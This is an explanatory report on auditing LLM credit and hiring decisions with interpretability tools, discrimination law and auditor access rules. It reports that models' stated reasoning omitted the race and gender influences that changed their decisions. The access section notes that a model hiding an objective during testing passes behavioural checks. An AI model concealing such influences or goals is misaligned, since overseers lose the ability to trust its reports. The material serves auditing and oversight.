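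For comparison, they searched the running list of numbers after the same layer, through which all the earlier information at that token has to pass. The direction they found there reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average. The reduction was 127.5% without the part of the direction least relevant to the heads that copy names, and 123.6% when they replaced the whole list. The three results are similar, as expected if the model normally uses the direction.

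Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a sound result. In the copying network, h₃ is clearly the value that carries x, but it would fail the test too. If one removes the part of its direction that can't affect the output, replacing what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as part of how networks spread information across many numbers, and they reject the word "illusion".

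They also note that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, because several components contribute to the same signal.

The reply shows that removing part of a direction can give false alarms, but it doesn't account for the −8%. If a direction has a large effect and the whole activation containing it has none, the analyst may say that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to reach one. This problem is less likely to affect the bus driver's trace, because the analyst copied the entire output of each head, and the model does produce those outputs. The risk is greater when someone alters a direction, such as one that tracks an applicant's sex.

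### Two accounts of one mechanism

The two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues cite examined small networks trained on group multiplication. In one version of the task, the network must find the single reshuffle of five cards that has the same result as two reshuffles in a row. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the network represents each reshuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the network sorts reshuffles into sets called cosets and works out which set the answer belongs to.

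Both papers had evidence from inside the network. Readers had no way to choose between them until 2025, when Wilson Wu and colleagues combined the two partly correct accounts in one framework.

A bank could end up in the same position if its analyst and the applicant's expert each traced the refusal and named different attention heads. The reviewer should first have both run their experiments on the same pair of applications, with the same output measure and the same kind of replacement. If they still disagree, each should predict the result of an experiment neither has run. If their predictions match every time, they may be describing the same mechanism in different terms.

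### Where an effect arises and where a repair works

A successful repair does not necessarily prove that a trace is correct, though developers may offer it as proof. If editing head A removes the neighbourhood's influence, it does not follow that head A was responsible for it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of inference can fail. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 652 facts it could recall, such as the country where a university is located.

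For each fact, Hase and colleagues traced which layers held the information. They then made the model give a false answer, using the editing method that Meng and colleagues had introduced along with causal tracing, and repeated the edit at several layers. Edits should have worked best at the layers where the trace had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, the correlation between the tracing results and the success of the edits was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

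Hase and colleagues found that which layer of the model they edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the result of the trace raised this only to 94.8%. They then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override information from another. Makelov and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that an edit to the weights can also work through a route the model normally doesn't use. On either account, the trace may correctly show where the model carries the information and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

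The experiments cover short factual statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't prove that the same holds for lending decisions. But they are reason enough to treat whether a repair worked and whether the trace is correct as separate questions. A developer who has edited head A should rerun the behavioural tests on the edited model, including on applications where the neighbourhood didn't matter before. Passing these tests would show that the repair worked, but would add no evidence that the trace is correct.

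### Replies to these objections

One response is to make the search for circuits more stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest designing search methods to favour components whose effects are consistent across inputs, and reporting a range of possible circuits instead of one. A reviewer can similarly ask the analyst to count how often each head appears across 100 resamples. If head A appears in 97 of them and head B in 61, the claim about head A is much better supported than the claim about head B.

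Such counts describe only the applications in the sample, so a reviewer can't extend them to kinds of applicants the sample doesn't contain. A stable result can also be wrong, because a search that makes the same mistake every time will score well.

Tests with known answers address that weakness. Shi and colleagues used two compiled models whose correct circuits are known because researchers wrote the programs first. One program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. If a tracing method can't find the circuit in such a model, nobody should trust it on a larger one. Success is less informative, because these models are much smaller and more orderly than one that has learned from vast amounts of text.

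A developer could set a more realistic test by training a copy of the lending model to penalise an invented branch code, then asking an analyst who doesn't know about the code to find out what changed. This tests whether she can discover a hidden influence, but the developer still wouldn't know which components should carry it.

A different reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* sets out this view, in which an explanation need only predict what the model will do and let people control it. Suppose the analyst predicts that disrupting heads A and B will remove at least half of the neighbourhood's effect in new refusals, and this happens in all 59 refusals tested. The bank can rely on that prediction even if heads C and D would have passed the same test.

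This argument is persuasive when an analyst claims only to predict. It does not support the claim that heads A and B are "the reason" for a refusal, because that claim rules out the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a prediction that looks useful needs a null baseline and a measure of uncertainty, like any other result.

### What a reviewer may accept

For a single decision, the reviewer may accept a statement of what happened when the analyst intervened. In the bus driver's case, it could read, "With this model version and template, replacing the outputs of heads A and B with those from the matched application lowered the refusal score from +1.2 to −0.2." Méloux and colleagues point out that fixing the input and the alteration determines such an effect exactly, so it involves no sampling error and another expert can reproduce it. The figures must come from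 replacements that were actually run. The reviewer should strike out any sentence that calls the heads the sole cause or treats their shares as a ranking of the reasons for refusal.

To accept a claim about one type of decision, she first needs a definition of the type, such as refusals under the current template where the neighbourhood figure is above 50%. She also needs a random sample of those refusals, results on applications not used in the search, resampling, a null baseline and a list of the failures. She may then accept a claim about frequency, for example that disrupting the two heads removed at least half of the neighbourhood's effect in at least 95% of such refusals. If the developer changes the model or the template, she can't rely on the claim until someone repeats the tests.

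She shouldn't accept a trace as proof of how a whole lending system decides, and still less as proof that the system ignores the neighbourhood. If disrupting a head has no effect, another head may have compensated for it. A trace of one figure also can't rule out the influence of a postcode or an employer's address. She may accept the trace as evidence about the language model's part in the decisions tested, but she should ask for behavioural tests of the complete system to cover the rest.

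## Testing whether a protected characteristic influenced decisions

The bus driver would have got his loan if the share of minority residents in his neighbourhood had been 12% instead of 62%. He may therefore have a discrimination claim, though the figure describes his neighbourhood rather than his own race, and the US rules for credit changed in 2026. Researchers' most direct attempts to answer an audit question by editing a model's internals have also concerned discrimination.

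### Different treatment and unequal effect

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a decision-maker treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In disparate impact, a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. For example, a lender might refuse everyone with less than two years in the same job. The rule applies to all applicants, but it may fail a disparate-impact test if it excludes far more women than men.

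Regulation B applied that test to credit for almost fifty years. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, includes the old wording. Under that wording, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal even if the lender intended no discrimination. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

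The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removed the disparate-impact test. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if it acts as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. The rule followed an executive order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had closed the parts of its investigations that relied on disparate impact before it proposed the change that November, according to *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, an article by the law firm Hinshaw. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

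Auditors should still measure unequal effects for mortgages and jobs. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, in 2015. For credit cards and car loans, NCLC points to state laws, and a plaintiff can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second on 29 October. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in that case, so it criticizes the rule as an advocate. The rule did not change the duty to give principal reasons.

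Experiments on a model can't establish what anyone intended. The software company's design notes might show why the template includes the neighbourhood figure, and the bank's emails might show that it kept the figure after a test revealed its effect. An association the language model learned from its training data is harder to classify. An employer that expressly uses race treats people differently even if its motives are good, but nobody wrote such a rule here. The bus driver's lawyer could argue that the bank adopted the model's output as its own decision, and the bank could reply that nobody meant to disadvantage him.

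### The mortgage audit

A behavioural test can show whether the neighbourhood changed decisions. Agarwal and colleagues ran one on mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in five US states had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application and replaced the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

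This produced 8,373 counterfactual pairs. The researchers gave both versions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four different prompts, for a total of 267,936 runs. To see whether a model refused the minority-neighbourhood versions more often, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both versions got the same decision. In its basic form, it calculates:

(n₁ − n₂)² ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

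Here n₁ is the number of applications the model refused only in the minority-neighbourhood version, and n₂ is the number it refused only in the White-neighbourhood version. If n₁ is 150 and n₂ is 50, the result is 100² ÷ 200 = 50. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, across 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The last column shows the number of combinations in which the minority-neighbourhood version received significantly more reason codes when the model refused both versions.

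| Model | Gap, plain prompt | Gap, told to ignore the neighbourhood | Gap, told to act as a fair-lending examiner | More reasons for refusal (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 | 12 |

The largest gap, 20.6 points, was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

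An auditor who checked only decisions would have passed Mistral-7B. But for those same New York neighbourhoods, the model gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the original figures and 2.56 with the altered ones. It gave "other", the least informative code for an applicant, in 51.3% of refusals with the original figures and 7.7% of refusals with the altered ones.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods in 7 of the 15 combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history.

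Instructions against bias were unreliable. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap in decisions, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. A milder instruction to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points and widened the difference in how often the model chose "other".

These gaps may not appear at a real lender. The prompts left out credit scores, savings and length of employment, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. The researchers also used a different text format from the one the models were trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. They didn't test larger or commercial models. Because they replaced the neighbourhood's relative income along with its minority share, the audit doesn't separate the two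 effects.

Even so, the audit shows that neighbourhood data changed these models' decisions. A bank that found the same pattern could delete both fields from its template and repeat the test, without tracing the model's internals. A plaintiff suing under the Fair Housing Act could cite that deletion as the less harmful alternative.

### Gaps that appear in realistic hiring prompts

Signs of race or sex are hard to remove from a résumé, because a college or a sports club can suggest either. An audit that tests only hiring decisions can also miss bias in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, résumés that differed only in name or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most recommended lower pay for women.

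Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points for four open models.

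Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in both commercial and open models. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps persisted when they removed it. In the mortgage audit, by contrast, the models disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a model will favour.

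Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. When three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap seen with Meta's description disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. A result from a vendor's test prompt is therefore weak evidence about an employer that uses a different prompt.

The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the influence. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgment of that influence in its reasoning.

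### Editing the race and gender directions

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information inside the model. They used a method called affine concept editing on four open models, with these steps at each layer:

1. They ran the model on synthetic texts about people of two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
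2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary widely anyway would not dominate. They scaled the result to length 1, which gave the direction u:

   u = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (σ + 0.0001), scaled to length 1

3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

   b = ½ (m₁ · u + m₂ · u)

4. While the model processed a real résumé, they moved every activation v to the midpoint along the direction and left the rest of it unchanged:

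   v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the average activation along the race direction is 9 for White applicants and 5 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 7. The edit subtracts 1.4 from a résumé with a value of 8.4 and adds 1.5 to one with a value of 5.5. Both end up at 7, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every token, for race and gender together. Gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them.

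The edit also worked when race was only implied. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although the race direction came from texts that signalled race through names.

They measured the loss of general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. Where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. An earlier version, which set the value along each direction to zero, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. In the invented example, zero would be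 far outside the usual range of 5 to 9.

Karvonen and Marks describe earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who used an automated search to find the part of the activations that encoded race in two smaller models. Erasing that part cut bias by about half, but the results did not generalise well to other prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks therefore took their directions from synthetic texts and tested them on real résumés.

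### Whether race information caused the gaps

This experiment provides good evidence that the information along these directions helped cause the gaps. The unedited models produced the gaps, and most of each gap disappeared when the edit removed that information. The midpoint also lies between values that the model normally produces, so the edit is less likely than a large shift to activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

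Editing a model along its race and gender directions doesn't show that those directions contain only race and gender. The names in the synthetic texts may also suggest age or social class, and a college may suggest prestige or region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. As a null baseline, a reviewer should ask for the same edit along random directions and along a direction for an unrelated concept.

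The edit changes every layer at once, so it also can't show which components used the information. A developer has to run a separate trace to find that out.

An average can hide decisions that depended on race. Suppose a model rejects ten candidates only when their names suggest they are Black and ten others only when their names suggest they are White. The average gap is zero even though race determined twenty decisions. An auditor should therefore count the individual decisions that still change with the name after the edit.

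The employer can rerun a rejected candidate's résumé twice, once with the edit and once with a different name. If both runs change the rejection to an interview, together they are much stronger evidence that race influenced the decision than either run alone. If only the edit changes the result, it may have altered something else.

### A direction for competence

A model might also favour one group by representing its members as more competent. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such a representation in three small open models. They averaged activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and for sentences typical of a beginner, then took the difference between the two averages as a competence direction.

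They added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the models assessed the same 111 résumés. This is called steering. It changed the share of candidates that the models would hire:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

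The experiment shows that changing the direction can alter decisions, but not that the models normally use it to decide. Subtracting the direction more than halved Llama-3-8B's hiring rate, yet without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on competence than those it accepted. If the model had been using this direction to select for competence, the accepted candidates should have scored higher.

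The evidence that competence explains bias in hiring is weaker still. In their main text, Fuentes and Mueller write that signals affecting the hiring rate differed between demographic groups. But in the appendix, they report no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or competence scores. An auditor should rely on the appendix because it contains the figures.

They did find differences in another task, in which users asked professional questions and mentioned their race, gender or income. Gemma-2-2B, for example, had higher competence scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers, however, hardly varied with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can miss bias that the model still represents.

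A difference in competence scores is a good reason to test more prompts, since Karvonen and Marks found that a model could seem unbiased until the prompt became realistic. But discrimination law applies to how people are treated, and a difference that never affects an answer or a decision harms nobody, though it could help show where to look for harm.

### Steering for counterfactual fairness

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would stay the same had the person belonged to a different group. Anderson and colleagues tried to achieve this by steering their transformer for tables, TabPFN, which is not a language model. One dataset concerned children's risk of urinary tract infection, the other the risk that a defendant would reoffend. They measured unfairness as:

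average of |predicted probability with race changed − predicted probability with the original race|

The formula drops the sign of each difference, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel out the way they can in a gap between group averages.

The researchers disabled each of the model's 12 layers in turn and chose layer 10 because disabling it reduced the race effect most. They subtracted the layer's activations for the race-changed version from those for the original and used the difference as a steering direction. For each of the two datasets, they derived one direction from pairs in which features that depend on race also changed, and another from pairs in which those features stayed the same. They tested all four directions on both datasets.

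At the strength Anderson and colleagues chose, the race effect fell in seven of the eight tests. The largest reduction was 15.4 percentage points, with a 5.5-point drop in accuracy. In the eighth test, the effect rose by 16.5 points, even though the direction came from the same dataset. They suspect the cause was features that correlate with race and had stayed the same in those pairs.

Steering can change the race effect, but the results don't show that layer 10 normally produces it. Disabling that layer had removed only 1.6% of the effect. Steering mostly reduced what the researchers call the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several tests. They interpret the indirect effect as the influence of race through correlated features, but by their formula it is the influence that passes through layer 10, so steering that layer mainly reduced an effect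 that bypassed it.

Strong steering may also make a model less responsive to everything, including legitimate factors. An auditor can check this by measuring how much the same steering shrinks the effect of a relevant fact, such as the child's temperature. If that effect shrinks as much as the effect of race, the steering has made the model less responsive in general.

### From an edited model to a lawful decision

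Even if a developer perfectly removes the race direction from an employer's tool, that doesn't show that the tool's decisions are lawful.

Editing the race direction may leave unequal effects unchanged. Suppose a model rejects every applicant with an employment gap and accepts everyone else. If 20 of 100 applicants in one racial group and 40 of 100 in another have a gap, the model accepts 80% and 60%, which gives the second group an impact ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Neither changing an applicant's race nor editing the race direction changes any decision, because the model uses only the employment gap. The employer might still have to justify that rule under a disparate-impact test.

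Proxies cause a similar problem in mortgages. A model could learn to refuse applicants from certain postcodes without representing race. The edit would have no race information to remove, and refusals would still be concentrated in minority neighbourhoods. Under the new Regulation B, that would be unlawful only if someone had intended the postcode as a proxy, but a claim under the Fair Housing Act would not require proof of intent. The auditor therefore also needs refusal rates by group.

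The tests also cover few of the groups the law protects. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White candidates and men with women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects religion, national origin, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance, and the Fair Housing Act adds disability and families with children. An edit could create a new gap for an untested group. A developer can claim a smaller gap only for the groups, prompts and model version it tested.

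Finding a direction that represents race inside a model doesn't prove that the model discriminates, either. A model that processes ordinary text will probably represent race somewhere, because people write about it.

### Whether the law permits the edit

An employer or lender that edits a race direction uses information about race to prevent race from influencing its decisions. US law protects members of both majority and minority groups, so either could challenge the edit. In the hiring tests, the edit removed an advantage for Black and female candidates, who might object that the employer had deliberately lowered their chances.

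Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or otherwise alter their results, on the basis of race or sex. A challenger could argue that a language model's assessment is such a test and that the edit alters its results. The employer could reply that the edit applies the same formula to every candidate and moves them all to the same point, without recording anyone's race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court restricted employers' power to discard test results because of their racial pattern, but accepted that employers may consider fairness between races when designing a test. An edit that the employer chooses before anyone applies is therefore easier to defend than one it adds after seeing who was rejected.

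In credit, the amended commentary to Regulation B allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a statistically sound scoring system. When lenders assess creditworthiness, it also bars them from considering information that they may collect only for a self-test of their own compliance. Measuring a race direction during a self-test is therefore easier to justify than using it in live decisions. The edit requires the software to calculate v · u, a number that tracks race, for each applicant. The lender could argue that it uses this number only to cancel the number's influence, but the regulation doesn't address that argument.

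In the EU, the GDPR generally prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Sex is not on its list of sensitive data, so a gender direction raises fewer problems. The Court of Justice has treated data as sensitive even when they reveal a protected fact only by inference. Calculating a race direction from invented people would probably avoid the rule, but applying it to a real applicant might not, because this produces a number from which someone could infer the applicant's race. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions based on sensitive data even more tightly.

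Article 10 of the AI Act, as originally adopted, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as limited access and deletion afterwards. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A developer that wants to use data on real applicants' ethnicity would therefore have to explain why it can't use synthetic texts, which worked for Karvonen and Marks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening this permission and extending it to deployers, so anyone relying on it should check the amended Act.

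## Giving auditors access and writing the audit file

A bank that uses a language model through a paid interface can't trace the bus driver's refusal. It sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back, so it can't save or replace an activation. The model's developer can run the trace, and so can an auditor who receives the weights or a supervised way to work with them. If the weights are public, the bank can download them and run the trace itself. It then has to confirm that its supplier runs the same version, because some hosts compress models to save memory.

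### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, defined the levels of access that later work builds on:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do about the bus driver's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Change 62% to 12% and see whether the answer changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of output words | Measure how close the decision was |
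| De facto white-box | Any experiment on the model, without being able to copy the weights | Trace the decision |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training | Trace the decision on her own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own test results | Find out why the template includes the neighbourhood figure |

With grey-box access, a bank can measure the neighbourhood's full effect on the deny-minus-approve score, but it can't tell where in the model that effect arises. Suppose the interface reports a probability of 0.60 for "deny" and 0.18 for "approve". The logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.60/0.18), is 1.2, which is exactly the score an analyst would read from the logits. The bank should ask for these probabilities in its contract.

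Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the tester thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

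*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system under review. An auditor who has a model's weights but no access to a bank's complete lending system could miss a rule that the bank applies after the model produces its output.

Outside testers still work mostly with inputs and outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary commitments with the access that independent testers routinely had under agreements from 2024 and 2025. In each of the paper's seven main cases, that access was insufficient for at least one claim the rules expect someone to check. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording, and deciding what access a law presumes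 partly requires judgement.

In the same paper, Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias and robustness. They think evidence from internals is necessary for claims that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Most of a lender's duties require only behavioural tests, so lenders have a reason not to ask for more access than they need. They need access to internals for narrower questions, such as what a model inferred from an applicant's letter or whether someone tampered with its weights.

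### Tracing without copying the weights

A developer that fears its weights will leak can still let an auditor run a trace. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards: an interface that accepts the auditor's analysis code, a secure room where the auditor works on the developer's machines, and confidentiality rules like those in other audited industries.

With any of these arrangements, the auditor must confirm that she is examining the model that refused the bus driver. She can rerun a random sample of applications from the bank's logs in the supervised environment and compare the results with the original ones. The bank should choose the sample, since a developer that knew it in advance could prepare for it.

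Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would rely less on trust. The verifier would work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the weights secret and can prove which program it ran. The developer would first state one testable claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of evidence:

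- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt should trigger the refusal;
- a trace that identifies the components on which the refusal depends;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set minimum results beforehand. For example, the probe would have to rank a relevant prompt above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time. The verifier would repeat the experiments within a fixed limit on computing time, such as one day on a single high-end graphics processor, and publish the outcome even if the experiments failed.

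Seth and Sankarapu report no results from such a pilot. They think sealed environments can already handle probes and smaller traces on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full tracing of models with more than 405 billion. For lending, the comparison of a model before and after safety training would often be irrelevant, because the model may have learned to associate neighbourhoods with default much earlier. Fixed thresholds, a limited budget and publication of failures would be useful in any audit contract.

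### Trade secrets and inspection powers

If a developer or bank refuses access, the applicant's best option in the EU is the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A supervisory authority or court examines the alleged trade secret, weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose to the applicant.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law doesn't allow this rule, because a member state can't decide in advance how the right of access weighs against the protection of business secrets. A lender may therefore persuade a court to keep its formula from the applicant, but it can't use secrecy to withhold every explanation.

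The bank might not hold the information itself. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority obtain any information it needs for its tasks from the controller and from any processor, which could include the software company. The authority's staff must keep what they learn confidential.

A judge may also want the applicant's expert to see the evidence. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people, including at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Courts can also publish the judgment with the secret passages removed. These measures are meant for lawsuits over misused trade secrets, so a court handling a request for an explanation may need another legal basis to use them.

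The AI Act gives separate powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. For a bank's own high-risk system, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under Article 74 as originally adopted, a developer must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and checks based on the documents and data have not been enough.

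Article 74 doesn't mention weights, which an authority would need for a trace. The authority could cite the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which covers technical information and embedded software, but a developer might dispute whether that includes a model on a remote server. The Act is more explicit elsewhere:

- Annex VII lets notified bodies, the outside assessors of some high-risk systems, examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort. They don't assess credit or hiring systems.
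- Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means when it evaluates the model.

Anyone relying on these powers should check the text as amended in 2026. Article 74 treats source code as a last resort, so a developer should expect an investigation to begin with its files. The better those files are, the weaker the case for going beyond them.

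### What another analyst needs to repeat the trace

The audit file should let a competent stranger obtain the same numbers without telephoning the first analyst. For the bus driver, it would contain:

| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A fingerprint of the weights, plus the tokenizer and numerical precision | A supplier can change a model without changing its name |
| Prompt | Every word sent to the model, including the supplier's own instructions, and the output settings | A small change in wording can move the score |
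| Input pairs | The applications with 62% and 12%, and every other alteration tried | The trace detects only components that respond to these changes |
| Output measure | Logit for "deny" minus logit for "approve", with the exact tokens and position | Another measure may rank the heads differently |
| Intervention | Outputs of heads A and B, at all tokens, copied from the matched application | Setting them to zero would be a different experiment |
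| Code | The program, software versions and random seeds | Two versions of a tool may search differently |
| Plan | The claim, its assumptions and the thresholds, with the date when the analyst fixed them | A reader can see that she didn't adjust them to the result |
| Results | All scores, failed checks and discarded runs | A success means less if it followed nine failures |
| Coverage | One refusal, or a random sample of refusals under a named template, with the groups it left out | The claim extends no further than this |
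| Access | Who ran the trace, on whose machines, and what they couldn't see | An independent trace deserves more weight than the developer's own |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the weights file. If a single number in the file changes, the code changes too.

Even with everything listed in the table, a second analyst may get +1.19 where the first got +1.20, because graphics processors round numbers differently. The file should state how large a difference is acceptable. The analyst can set this limit by running the same application several times on different machines. The file should also flag any decision where "deny" and "approve" are so nearly tied that rounding alone could change the answer.

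The bus driver's application also contains personal data. Blacking out his name would change the text and perhaps the score. The analyst can instead swap in an invented name with the same number of tokens, then check that the scores and the results of the main replacements stay the same. If they do, she can share that version and keep the original under stricter control.

### Updates that void the result

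The file should also list which changes end its validity:

| Change | Effect on the trace | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, compression or any other change to the weights | No claim about the new model stands | The whole trace |
| New template or instructions | Claims don't extend to applications in the new format | The pairs and replacements, on a new sample |
| New approval rule outside the model | Scores stand, but decisions may differ | The complete system on the logged applications |
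| New processors or software | None, if the scores stay within the limit | The stored pairs and replacements |

After a model update, the analyst has to repeat the replacements as well as check that the bus driver's two applications still score +1.2 and −0.8, because the updated model could produce the same scores through different heads.

Colorado requires notice only of updates likely to materially affect the outputs. A bank that relies on a trace needs a contract that requires the supplier to report every change to the weights and to keep the old version available for as long as someone might dispute a decision.

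### Different settings, different findings

Repeating a trace with the same settings shows that the analyst recorded it correctly, but not what another analyst would have found with equally reasonable settings. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary.

Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of replacement, the output measure and the prompt wording, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a developer might put in its technical file, describing which part of the model carried out the computation and how widely the computation was spread.

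Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale calculated two figures from them:

flip rate = share of all pairs of analyses that lead to different statements

modal share = share of analyses that lead to the most common statement

If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late layers, the modal share (the share giving the most common answer) would be 60%. The flip rate (the share of pairs that disagree) would be 53%, or 24 of the 45 possible pairs. In the experiment, the modal share was 41.1% and the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers.

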